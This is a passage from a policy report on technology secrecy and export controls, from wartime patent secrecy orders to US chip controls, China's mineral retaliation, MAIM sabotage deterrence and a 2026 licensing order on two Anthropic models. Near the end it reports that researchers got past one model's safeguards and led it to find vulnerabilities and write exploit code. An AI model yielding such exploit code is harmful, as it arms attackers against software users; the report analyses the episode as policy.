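If terms from sealed patents had appeared as often as terms from other patents, about four would have been in the 1944 catalogue and five in the 1946 one. By the mid-1950s, both groups of terms appeared at nearly the same rate. The numbers are small, and the result came mainly from patents belonging to companies other than Du Pont. Du Pont may have been unable to license those inventions, or competitors may have sold something similar.

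The orders do seem to have kept information out of print. Gross tracked 1,143 word stems that were new to patent titles during the war, including "radar" and "penicillin", in the full text of other patents and in Google's collection of scanned books. Stems from sealed patents were no more common than the rest before 1945, but their use jumped when secrecy ended. However, the government was also classifying its own research and restricting information in other ways, so the effect cannot be attributed to secrecy orders alone. Information kept out of print could also still reach spies.

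These losses did not clearly slow whole fields. Types of technology with the most secrecy orders grew faster than others before, during and after the war, apart from a drop between 1946 and 1948 that may have come from the end of wartime research. Gross warns that whole fields have no good comparison group. Still, the wartime programme offers little evidence that secrecy can slow a technology in general, even though it sealed a far larger share of applications than the patent office does today.

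### Orders under the 1951 Act

The effect of a peacetime secrecy order is hard to measure because nobody can cite a patent that is still hidden. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) instead counts citations to the earlier patents that the hidden ones built on. Suppose a public patent, A, leads to an improvement, B, and the government seals B. People who would have improved on B would often have cited A as well. If they never learn of B, A should receive fewer citations than a similar patent whose successor stayed public.

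The study began with 2,542 patents that had been under secrecy orders and whose applications were filed between 1982 and 2000. It matched the older patents that these inventions built on with others of the same type and age that had received exactly the same number of citations up to that point. The main comparison covered orders lasting at least three years, with 505 older patents in the secrecy group and 1,244 in the control group.

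During the secrecy period, patents whose successors were kept secret received 1.35 fewer citations than the control group, a shortfall equal to 41 percent of the average for the whole sample, or 36 percent of the control group's average. A statistical model better suited to counts put the shortfall at 29 percent. The shortfall was still there five years after the secret patents became public. A separate test also found fewer later patents with similar wording, whether or not they cited the original.

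Orders that lasted less than a year had no detectable effect, as one would expect if secrecy caused the shortfall. At that time, the patent office did not publish an application until it granted the patent, which usually took about two years, so a short order would not usually have delayed publication.

As in the wartime study, secrecy hurt people outside the defence world the most. Citations from organisations without Pentagon research contracts fell by about 70 percent, compared with just over a quarter for contractors. Secrecy had no clear effect on citations from inventors within 100 kilometres of the older patent's owner, but it reduced citations from those more than 1,000 kilometres away by about a third. Nearby inventors may have learned enough from other sources.

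Both studies measure follow-on work in particular lines of research, and some of the inventors may have worked on something else instead, so the results do not show that secrecy orders cut invention in a field by 40 percent. Only 18 of the 725 sealed patents in the matched sample were in the main class for computers and data processing. De Rassenfosse and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to secrecy that companies choose for themselves.

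Evidence from the opposite policy also suggests that secrecy slows invention. After the United States began publishing most patent applications 18 months after filing, patenting and research spending rose, according to an article from CEPR, a European network of economists. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed the change because they expected it to discourage inventors.

### The graphite measurement

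Supporters of research secrecy often cite a case from nuclear physics. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* records that in the spring of 1940 Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Herbert Anderson measured more accurately how many neutrons carbon absorbs. The physicists did not publish the result, which suggested that graphite, a form of carbon, would make a good moderator.

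Szilard's first attempt to persuade others to keep quiet collapsed in 1939, when Frédéric Joliot in Paris published his own results and declined to cooperate. Self-censorship among physicists took more than a year to become fairly complete, according to Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret* (1976). In February 1940, Szilard sent *Physical Review* a paper on chain reactions in uranium and carbon. The editor, Tate (1940), acknowledged receipt, but Szilard then withheld the paper.

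In January 1941 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. Germany turned to heavy water but never obtained enough of it. According to a history of classification from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which Mark and Scher quote, the German programme might have gone very differently if its scientists had known the American result.

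*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) disputes this account. It recalculates the wartime measurements with modern values and finds that German graphite really was worse, mainly because of boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons very strongly.

| Material | Neutron absorption (millibarns) | Impurities, as equivalent boron (parts per million) |
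|---|---|---|
| German Siemens graphite | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Ordinary American graphite (AGX) | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Best American graphite (AGOT) | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | 0 |

The Americans could make purer graphite mainly because their raw material, petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, was unusually clean. Siemens had also used American coke, but its imports ended in January 1940. Park and colleagues conclude that Bothe was right to reject the graphite available in Germany.

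The American result might still have helped, because Bothe was wrong about carbon itself. He estimated its absorption cross-section at 7.5 millibarns, more than twice the true figure, and wrote that even the best manufacturing methods were unlikely to make it usable. The American measurement would have shown him that impurities were the problem. But Wilhelm Hanle, another German physicist, found the boron within months, so the German programme already had most of the information it needed to correct the mistake. The shortage of pure material was probably a greater obstacle than secrecy.

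Silence from researchers can also reveal that they are working in secret. In June 1940, Soviet physicists reported in *Physical Review* that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. The American physicist Herbert York wrote that the lack of any American response helped convince the Soviets that the United States had a large secret project.

### Cryptography

American officials tried for more than twenty years to contain civilian research on codes. Before the 1970s, the government employed most of the country's cryptographers and controlled their work. In 1976, two Stanford researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the idea of public key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. Within two years, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had turned it into a practical method, RSA.

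Fischer and colleagues describe how the NSA responded. In 1977 it told the National Science Foundation, the main public funder, that the law gave the NSA exclusive control over cryptography research. A foundation official challenged this, and the NSA settled for reviewing grant proposals. That July, an NSA employee warned an engineering society that papers at its coming conference might break federal rules. The conference went ahead, and MIT's lawyers successfully defended the university's right to send copies of the RSA paper abroad.

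In 1978 the patent office also imposed secrecy orders on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and a voice scrambler by a group of private inventors in Seattle. Both orders drew public protest, and the government lifted them within months. In the early 1980s the NSA and the universities moved to a voluntary system in which researchers could send their papers to the agency for review. The agency could suggest changes but could not forbid publication.

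The Reagan administration gave the NSA more power. A 1982 order removed the requirement to weigh the public interest before classifying information, and a 1984 directive extended protection to some unclassified data. Even so, according to Fischer and colleagues, the agency increasingly recognised that it could not stop the research from spreading.

Export rules on encryption lasted longer. Until 1996 the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon, and companies could generally export mass-market products only if they used short keys, typically of 40 bits. Computers of the mid-1990s could try all of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys within days. Programmers abroad wrote their own strong encryption, and Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP spread worldwide after its release in 1991. Facing industry pressure and court challenges, the government moved commercial encryption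 to the Commerce Department's less strict rules in 1996 and removed most of the remaining limits in 2000. By 2017 the FBI could not open about 7,500 phones and other devices that it had legal authority to search.

The export rules probably delayed the everyday use of strong encryption, because companies sold weakened products for years. The rules did not keep the methods from anyone who wanted them. Complete secrecy had not worked for long either. British government mathematicians had discovered the main ideas of public key cryptography by 1973 and kept them secret until 1997, but the American researchers found them independently within a few years of the British.

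### How fast AI methods spread

The wartime firms had planned to patent and disclose their inventions. An AI laboratory that keeps a training method as a trade secret already withholds it from other researchers, so a government secrecy order would deprive them of less. For example, OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training method. A secrecy order would harm follow-on work most where AI researchers still publish, as many do at universities and Chinese companies.

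Keeping a method secret has not kept it exclusive for long. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining how it had trained the model or showing users o1's full reasoning. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its training method. That delay was far shorter than the two and a half years that secrecy added to patents sealed in 1940. DeepSeek could test the model OpenAI was selling, and rivals have a better idea of where to look once they know an approach works.

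The rest of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is less direct. The best open-weight models trail the best closed models by about three to seven months, which suggests that no secret has kept followers far behind. The size of that gap partly reflects distillation, so it does not show how quickly any particular secret leaked.

The formula for a follower's delay can show what longer secrecy would be worth. Suppose algorithms become *a* times as efficient each year, total effective compute grows by a factor *g*, and a rival with equally many chips learns each improvement *L* months late. The rival is then behind by

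*T* = *L* × ln *a* / ln *g*.

If efficiency grows threefold a year and effective compute fifteenfold, each month of secrecy delays the rival by about 0.4 months. A four-month secret delays it by about seven weeks, and a one-year secret by nearly five months. A secret that lasted as long as the extra delay for patents sealed in 1940 would set the rival back a year. These figures assume that the rival makes no improvements of its own, so they are upper estimates for a country with strong researchers, such as China.

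An AI invention would be hard to keep secret for a year. Researchers can publish before an order arrives, and staff change employers. California, where many leading laboratories are based, does not enforce most noncompete agreements. An order would still forbid departing employees who knew of it to disclose the invention, but it would be hard to prove that a new employer had used what they remembered. Fischer and colleagues also doubted that the government could impose secrecy on AI inventions on a large scale without people noticing.

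The graphite physicists had a much easier task. They needed only a few groups to cooperate, yet one refusal in Paris defeated the first attempt. Thousands of researchers work on AI in competing companies and countries, and many of them are beyond the reach of an American order.

Chip design, with its many patents, is closer to the industries in the wartime study. A small company with one valuable invention could lose its market if an order stopped it from selling. A large company with government contracts would probably cope better, as contractors did in both studies.

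Automated research could make secrets easier or harder to keep. If AI systems run most of the experiments, a laboratory needs fewer employees who know how a method works, so fewer people can take it elsewhere. But a rival with similar systems could test thousands of possible methods to find the one its competitor is hiding. A country with fewer chips could run fewer of those tests, so secrets would probably last longer if chip controls were also working.

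## Retaliation and the risk of conflict

Critics warn that chip controls could provoke trade retaliation, a faster race to build AI, or even war. China has retaliated in trade, and the United States has weakened some controls in return for relief. It is harder to tell whether the controls have made China race faster. Nothing since 2022 shows that they have made war more likely, but the arguments that they could do so matter because a war would be so destructive.

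### China's mineral controls

China dominates the supply of several minerals that manufacturers in other countries need. It produces about 98 percent of the world's primary gallium and about 60 percent of its germanium, which go into specialised chips, radar and infrared optics. It also mines roughly half of the world's antimony, which goes into ammunition and flame retardants.

Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, give China even more leverage, because some of them go into the strong magnets in cars, missiles and data-centre equipment. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025) that China did about 60 percent of the mining and 91 percent of the refining of the magnet metals in 2024, and made 94 percent of the finished magnets.

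China began to require export licences for these materials in 2023. Most of its measures came soon after an American or allied one:

| Chinese measure | What came before it | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium | Dutch controls on chipmaking machines, three days earlier | Timing |
| October 2023: licences for more kinds of graphite | Tighter US chip rules, three days earlier | Timing |
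| August 2024: licences for antimony | No major US step just before | Weak |
| December 2024: ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | US controls on memory and chipmaking tools, one day earlier | Timing, very close |
| April 2025: licences for seven rare earths | New US tariffs, two days earlier | Timing, very close |
| October 2025: five more rare earths, and foreign goods that contain Chinese ones | US Affiliates Rule, ten days earlier | Timing, and the later truce |

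The Affiliates Rule is the September 2025 measure that extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones.

China usually justifies its mineral controls on grounds of national security and non-proliferation, so outsiders have to infer that they are retaliation. It was more open in August 2026, in a dispute that did not concern AI chips. According to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026), the commerce ministry said it was responding to measures by the US Federal Communications Commission and the Department of Homeland Security. Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026) reports that the response included tighter controls on exports of drone parts to the United States.

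China's most damaging mineral export controls, those of April 2025, followed American tariffs. The American ban on Nvidia's H20 chip cannot have caused them, because it came several days later. China had also held back rare earths from Japan in 2010, during a dispute over islands. It would therefore probably have restricted mineral exports to the United States at some point even without the American chip controls, though those controls gave it more occasions to do so.

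### What the mineral controls cost

Chinese magnet exports fell sharply in April and May 2025. Carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere ran short, and some of them temporarily closed factories. European prices for some of the controlled metals rose to six times the Chinese price, according to the IEA.

The October 2025 controls would have gone much further. From December, a foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export a product if controlled Chinese materials made up more than 0.1 percent of its value. The rule resembled the foreign direct product rule, which the United States uses to control chips made in Taiwan. In its 2026 outlook for critical minerals, the IEA estimated that the controls, if fully implemented, would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk.

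That figure is the value of goods that depend on the materials, so it is far larger than the likely loss. Still, it shows why a small trade gives China so much leverage. If rare earths tripled in price, a car would cost only 0.1 percent more, but a factory that cannot get rare-earth magnets cannot finish the car.

Stockpiling would reduce this leverage quite cheaply. The IEA puts the net cost for 11 high-risk materials at less than $900 million a year for all countries other than the dominant supplier. A separate supply chain for rare-earth magnets would require about $60 billion over ten years. New refineries in the United States and Malaysia have helped cut China's share of rare-earth refining from 90 percent in 2023 to 85 percent in 2025, according to a Reuters report in Hiru News, and that share could fall to 70 percent by 2035. Magnet factories are further behind, as those planned outside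 China could use only about a third of the rare earths that mines outside China are expected to produce by 2035. China will therefore keep much of its leverage for years.

### The truce of 2025

Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea on 30 October 2025. China suspended its October controls for a year, along with the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. According to Fortune (2025), the White House said China would also end its investigations of American chip companies. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year. It also paused some tariffs and dropped a threatened 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods, the South China Morning Post reported.

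China also promised general licences, which would let exporters supply American customers without applying for each sale. The White House said this effectively removed the April 2025 controls, but Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) says exporters of the seven controlled metals still need case-by-case licences.

In the truce, the United States gave up a rule on company ownership that it had introduced only weeks earlier, but it kept its controls on AI chips.

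When the one-year suspensions ran out in November 2026, both sides extended them. On 9 November China extended its pause on the October 2025 controls by two months, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) took effect the same day and extended the American suspension to the same end date. China also extended its suspension of an export ban on 16 American entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

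| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China's October 2025 controls on rare earths and batteries | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
| China's April 2025 licences for seven rare earths | In force |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to the US military | In force |
| US Affiliates Rule | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
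| US controls on AI chips | In force, and tighter since November |

### China's answer to the November chip rule

A week after the United States and China extended their truce, the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures "if the US persists" but also asked for talks, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*.

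The United States persisted, and the rule took effect on 19 November. Five days later, China extended its pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban. The pause was about to expire, and China could have retaliated by letting it lapse. A Chinese trade researcher described the extension as "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). As of early December, China did not appear to have carried out its threat.

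A new chip control therefore does not automatically bring retaliation, but China may only be waiting. The pauses end in January, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February to obtain licences under the new rule. China would lose little by delaying its response until it sees how strictly the United States enforces the rule.

Retaliation has already changed American chip policy. When the government allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters that it had put the chip in the trade deal "with the magnets". China used minerals to win back some access to technology then, and again when the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, so it has a reason to try again. A government that plans to rely on chip controls for years would first need mineral stockpiles and magnet factories.

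### Does denial make a rival hurry?

When one country arms itself for safety, another may see a threat and arm too, leaving both less safe. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. Chip controls could start one in AI because China can infer from them that the United States considers AI decisive and intends to stay ahead. Chinese leaders who had doubted that advanced AI mattered might then spend more on it and accept more risk.

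Secrecy can have the same effect by hiding a rival's progress. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles but kept their number secret, and American officials feared it would soon have hundreds. By late 1961 satellite photographs had helped show that it had only a handful. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. A government that classified its AI research might frighten its rival in the same way, even if the research was going badly.

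Supporters of denial reply, as Amodei did, that a developer with a clear lead can take the time to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which Ding cites, uses a theoretical model to show when this is true. In its simplest version, two developers know each other's abilities. Each chooses a level of caution *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. Caution slows a developer down, so the developer with the higher value of ability minus caution wins. The leader is ahead in ability by Δ. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a developer dislikes losing. At *e* = 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, and near 0 it is almost as good as winning.

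If the leader chooses caution *s*, the follower can overtake only by lowering its own caution to just under *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which means *s* ≤ Δ / *e*.

The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or full caution if that number is above 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the chance of a safe outcome is 50 percent. If chip controls raise the lead to 0.4 and nothing else changes, the chance rises to 67 percent. But if the controls also raise enmity to 0.8, the chance is still 50 percent. In this model, controls make the race safer only if they increase the lead proportionally more than they increase enmity.

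The model also gives some support to secrecy, because developers in it who know exactly how close their rivals are take more risks on average than those who do not. However, the developers in the model start with an accurate idea of the range of possible abilities. The American officials who feared a missile gap lacked this knowledge, and governments that suspect a secret AI project may lack it too. The model also leaves out the leader's domestic competitors, who would make it harder for the leader to be cautious.

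Some evidence supports Castro's view that the controls made China hurry to produce its own chips. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn 2026), a pseudonymous newsletter article, points to China's third national chip fund, which raised $47.5 billion in 2024, and to local rules that made state-owned data centres buy more than half their chips at home. But the fund continued an older trend. China's first fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, and the second raised about 204 billion yuan in 2019, an increase of 47 percent. The third raised 344 billion yuan, 69 percent more than the second. The controls are only one possible reason for this modest acceleration.

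A country can also make more chips at home to secure the supply for its factories and phones, without taking more risks with AI or rushing to build superintelligence. The evidence so far therefore better supports the claim that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking than the claim that they make Chinese AI developers careless.

### Taiwan

TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Some people in Taiwan call the industry a "silicon shield" because a war would cut off chips that China needs too. In February 2025 the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in his newsletter, Stratechery, that American controls weaken this shield. If China already cannot buy the best Taiwanese chips, it loses less by destroying the factories that make them, and the United States would lose much more than China.

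A rough calculation shows how strong the incentive could be. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power. If a war stopped 90 percent of Nvidia's production and did not affect Huawei's, Huawei's output would be almost 40 percent of what Nvidia still produced.

But after a war over Taiwan, China would still be far behind in installed chips. It had about 9 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the war would not destroy American data centres. The war would slow the growth of the American lead for some years but not remove it. It might also reduce Huawei's chip production, since about a third of the company's 2026 chips depend on foreign memory.

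Chinese customers still provided about 11 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2024, mostly for chips that the AI rules do not cover. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would reduce China's output by 16.7 percent in its first year, or roughly $3 trillion. China spent almost $18 billion on H20 chips between 2024 and April 2025, less than 1 percent of that loss. Losing access to AI chips therefore changes the economic cost of a war very little, unless Chinese leaders believe that AI will decide which country is stronger. The expectation that powerful AI will arrive soon, which supports strict controls, also makes this belief more plausible.

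China's behaviour so far suggests that Taiwan's politics matters more to it than chips. It held large military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited the island and two months before the first broad chip controls. In 2024 it held exercises after the inauguration of Taiwan's new president and again after his National Day speech.

People who fear a war over chips also cite Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The United States had supplied about 80 percent of Japan's oil until it cut off the supply that summer. The comparison is imperfect because Japan's navy could not have operated for more than about two years without new oil, whereas China's forces can operate without Nvidia's newest chips. China has also been under the controls for four years and has built substitutes. The danger would be greater if Chinese leaders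 came to think, as Japan's did, that they had to act before a fixed date or lose for good.

### Sabotage as deterrence

A country that fears losing the AI race permanently could attack its rival's AI project rather than Taiwan. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, base a theory of deterrence on this threat. They argue that no great power would let a rival build an AI that could dominate it or escape control. Each would sabotage the other's project first, and since both know this, neither should try to build such an AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

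A state could begin by spying on a rival's AI project, then covertly corrupt a training run, attack a data centre's power or cooling with software, and finally bomb the building. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to agree on the order of these steps, build data centres far from cities and let each other verify what their AI projects are doing. They oppose a secret American crash programme to build superintelligence because China would probably notice it and respond.

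If MAIM is right, chip controls that leave China far behind make sabotage more likely, which is a problem for supporters of a large American lead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang favour keeping advanced chips from terrorists and rogue states, and they want the United States to make more chips at home in case China invades Taiwan. But they want a balance between great powers, while Anthropic wants an American lead of one or two years.

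Critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. In March 2025, RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. MAIM requires a state to attack first, against a project that may still look like ordinary business, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens a state with destruction after it attacks. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that governments could not see enough of a rival's progress, that sabotage might fail, and that nobody had defined what would trigger an act of sabotage.

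The delay formula supports doubts about how much sabotage would achieve. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, destroying half of a developer's chips sets it back by ln 2 / ln 15 of a year, or about three months. An attacker would have to strike repeatedly, and each strike would increase the risk of war. The delay could be longer if sabotage also destroyed research or slowed the building of new data centres.

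Supporters can answer that the threat can deter without being certain. A company might hesitate to spend $100 billion on a data centre that a rival could disable, and a project that needs gigawatts of power is hard to hide. But better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs, and research secrecy would hide those algorithms. A rival that could no longer judge the danger might attack too early or too late. Secrecy would therefore weaken this kind of deterrence, which depends on each side seeing what the other is doing.

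### Allies under pressure from both sides

The United States needs the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of chipmaking machines, so China can retaliate against them too. In September 2024, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened Japan with severe economic retaliation if it tightened its controls further. Toyota feared that China would cut off minerals it needed to make cars.

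The Dutch have already had such a crisis. In June 2025 American officials told the Dutch government that Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in Nijmegen, would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to avoid American restrictions, according to documents in a Dutch court case. The Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to Nexperia on 29 September, and the Dutch government took control of the company a day later, citing poor management. American pressure was probably only one of its reasons. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. Carmakers in several countries ran short of chips, and those in Europe bore much of the cost. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

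Allies also fear that the United States will cut them off. In June 2026, an American export order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude from this that access to the best AI is a privilege that the producing country can withdraw within days, whatever its alliances. Most countries cannot afford to train a replacement, since the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year.

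Smaller countries have been advised to negotiate guarantees of access, share computing facilities with their neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so American restrictions could push allies towards Chinese technology. Chatham House also advises countries allied with the United States to spread their digital infrastructure among like-minded states, because they cannot rely on an AI supply that Washington controls. The alliance on chipmaking machines has held so far, but each sudden American restriction gives allies another reason to reduce the dependence that makes American controls work.

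### The US–China talks on AI

Trump and Xi discussed AI three times in 2026 while chip controls were in force. Their first meeting, in Beijing in May, produced no signed AI agreement, and the American chips that Washington had licensed for China had still not shipped by September, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

The September summit in Washington achieved a little more. The two countries held a dialogue on AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*) and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs but says analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under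 human control’* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the remote-access rule took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting despite the new friction over chips. The leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but Trump gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements after the talks.

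China says the chip rule departs from what the two leaders had agreed, and Ding expects tighter controls to make China less willing to cooperate on safety. The talks went ahead anyway, three days after the United States announced the rule. China also has its own reason to want an incident channel, since an accident with an American model could harm it whether or not it can buy American chips.

The controls did not visibly help either. In principle, the United States could offer China more chips in exchange for commitments on AI safety, as Belfield's proposed agreement would. Instead it allowed sales of the H200 in return for a share of the revenue and sales of the H20 in return for magnets. China then limited its companies' purchases of the H200, which suggests that offering slightly outdated chips would win few concessions. Offering the newest chips might win more, but it would give up much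 of the lead the controls are meant to protect.

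## What the law allows

American law gives the government wide power to keep technology from foreigners, but much less power to stop people from publishing what they know. The chip controls are therefore legally secure, while a ban on publishing AI research would face a constitutional challenge that the government might well lose.

### What ECRA authorises

ECRA lets the government control the export of goods, software and technology from the United States, their re-export from one foreign country to another, and their transfer within a foreign country. It also lets the government restrict what Americans do to help certain weapons programmes and foreign intelligence services, even if no American product is involved. BIS relied on that power in October 2022 when it stopped Americans from servicing machines in China's advanced chip factories.

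Congress wrote that the government should use export controls only after considering their effect on the economy, and only as far as national security or foreign policy requires. But companies can rarely enforce these conditions in court, because Congress also exempted nearly everything the Bureau of Industry and Security does under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act. That is the law people normally use to ask a court to overturn an agency's decision as unreasonable.

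A company can still argue that a control violates the Constitution or that BIS has plainly exceeded its powers. Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, made the second argument after BIS put it on the Entity List in 2020 over alleged forced labour. It said ECRA did not allow BIS to list anyone for human rights abuses. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing because the act did not clearly prohibit it. In a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said claims that an agency has exceeded its powers rarely succeed.

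### Letters to a single company

BIS can require a single company to get a licence for certain exports by sending it an "is informed" letter, without writing a general rule. The requirement begins at once, and BIS does not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, often before issuing a public rule. Nvidia received one about the A100 and H100 in August 2022, six weeks before the first broad chip controls.

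Letters are also useful for bargaining, because BIS can withdraw them as easily as it sends them. In May 2025 it told the leading suppliers of chip design software to stop certain sales to China. It lifted the restriction about six weeks later, as part of a trade agreement.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the agency's letters to individual companies do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). At the same hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy in these private letters. Unlike a published rule, which also binds a company's competitors, a letter can leave them free to sell a similar product.

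### Published information and fundamental research

The EAR do not apply to "published" technology and software, meaning material that the public can obtain without restrictions on passing it on. An AI researcher can publish a paper without BIS's permission by posting it on a public website, handing it out at an open conference, or sending it to a journal with the intention that it become public.

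A related exemption covers fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared, and for which the researchers have accepted no commercial or security restrictions on publication. The exemption lets a university have a Chinese doctoral student help develop a new training method without a deemed-export licence, as long as the laboratory intends to publish the method. It doesn't cover a company that keeps the same method as a trade secret, so the company would need a licence to teach the method to a Chinese engineer if BIS controlled that technology for China.

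The same principle covers open-weight models, because weights are published once a developer posts them for anyone to download. Even the AI Diffusion Rule exempted such models, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. A developer would be in a weaker position if a letter from BIS arrived while the weights were still private. The wording of the exemption suggests that the developer could avoid the letter's restrictions by publishing the weights, but a manager who acted on that reading would risk prison.

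BIS wrote the exemption for published material and can narrow it. Some published encryption software remains under the EAR. In 2020 BIS also made an exception for computer files that let a machine produce the main part of a gun, so posting those files online does not free them from control. BIS could write a similar exception for model weights. The main legal obstacle would be the First Amendment's protection of speech.

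The Berman Amendment, part of the sanctions law known as IEEPA, stops the President from using that law to block "informational materials" such as books and films. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) separately bars the government from using ECRA's powers to control items that the amendment protects, with some exceptions, although Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the amendment as a limit that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) lack. No court appears to have decided whether model weights or a chatbot's answers are informational materials.

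### The Mythos and Fable order

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a letter to restrict an AI model for the first time. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The two sides disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). An official told Axios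 that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

Anthropic had a financial reason to play down the danger, but it offered a specific test. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tried could also reproduce the demonstration.

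On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not permanent residents, whom the EAR treat like citizens. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

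Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that a narrow flaw should not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It added that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

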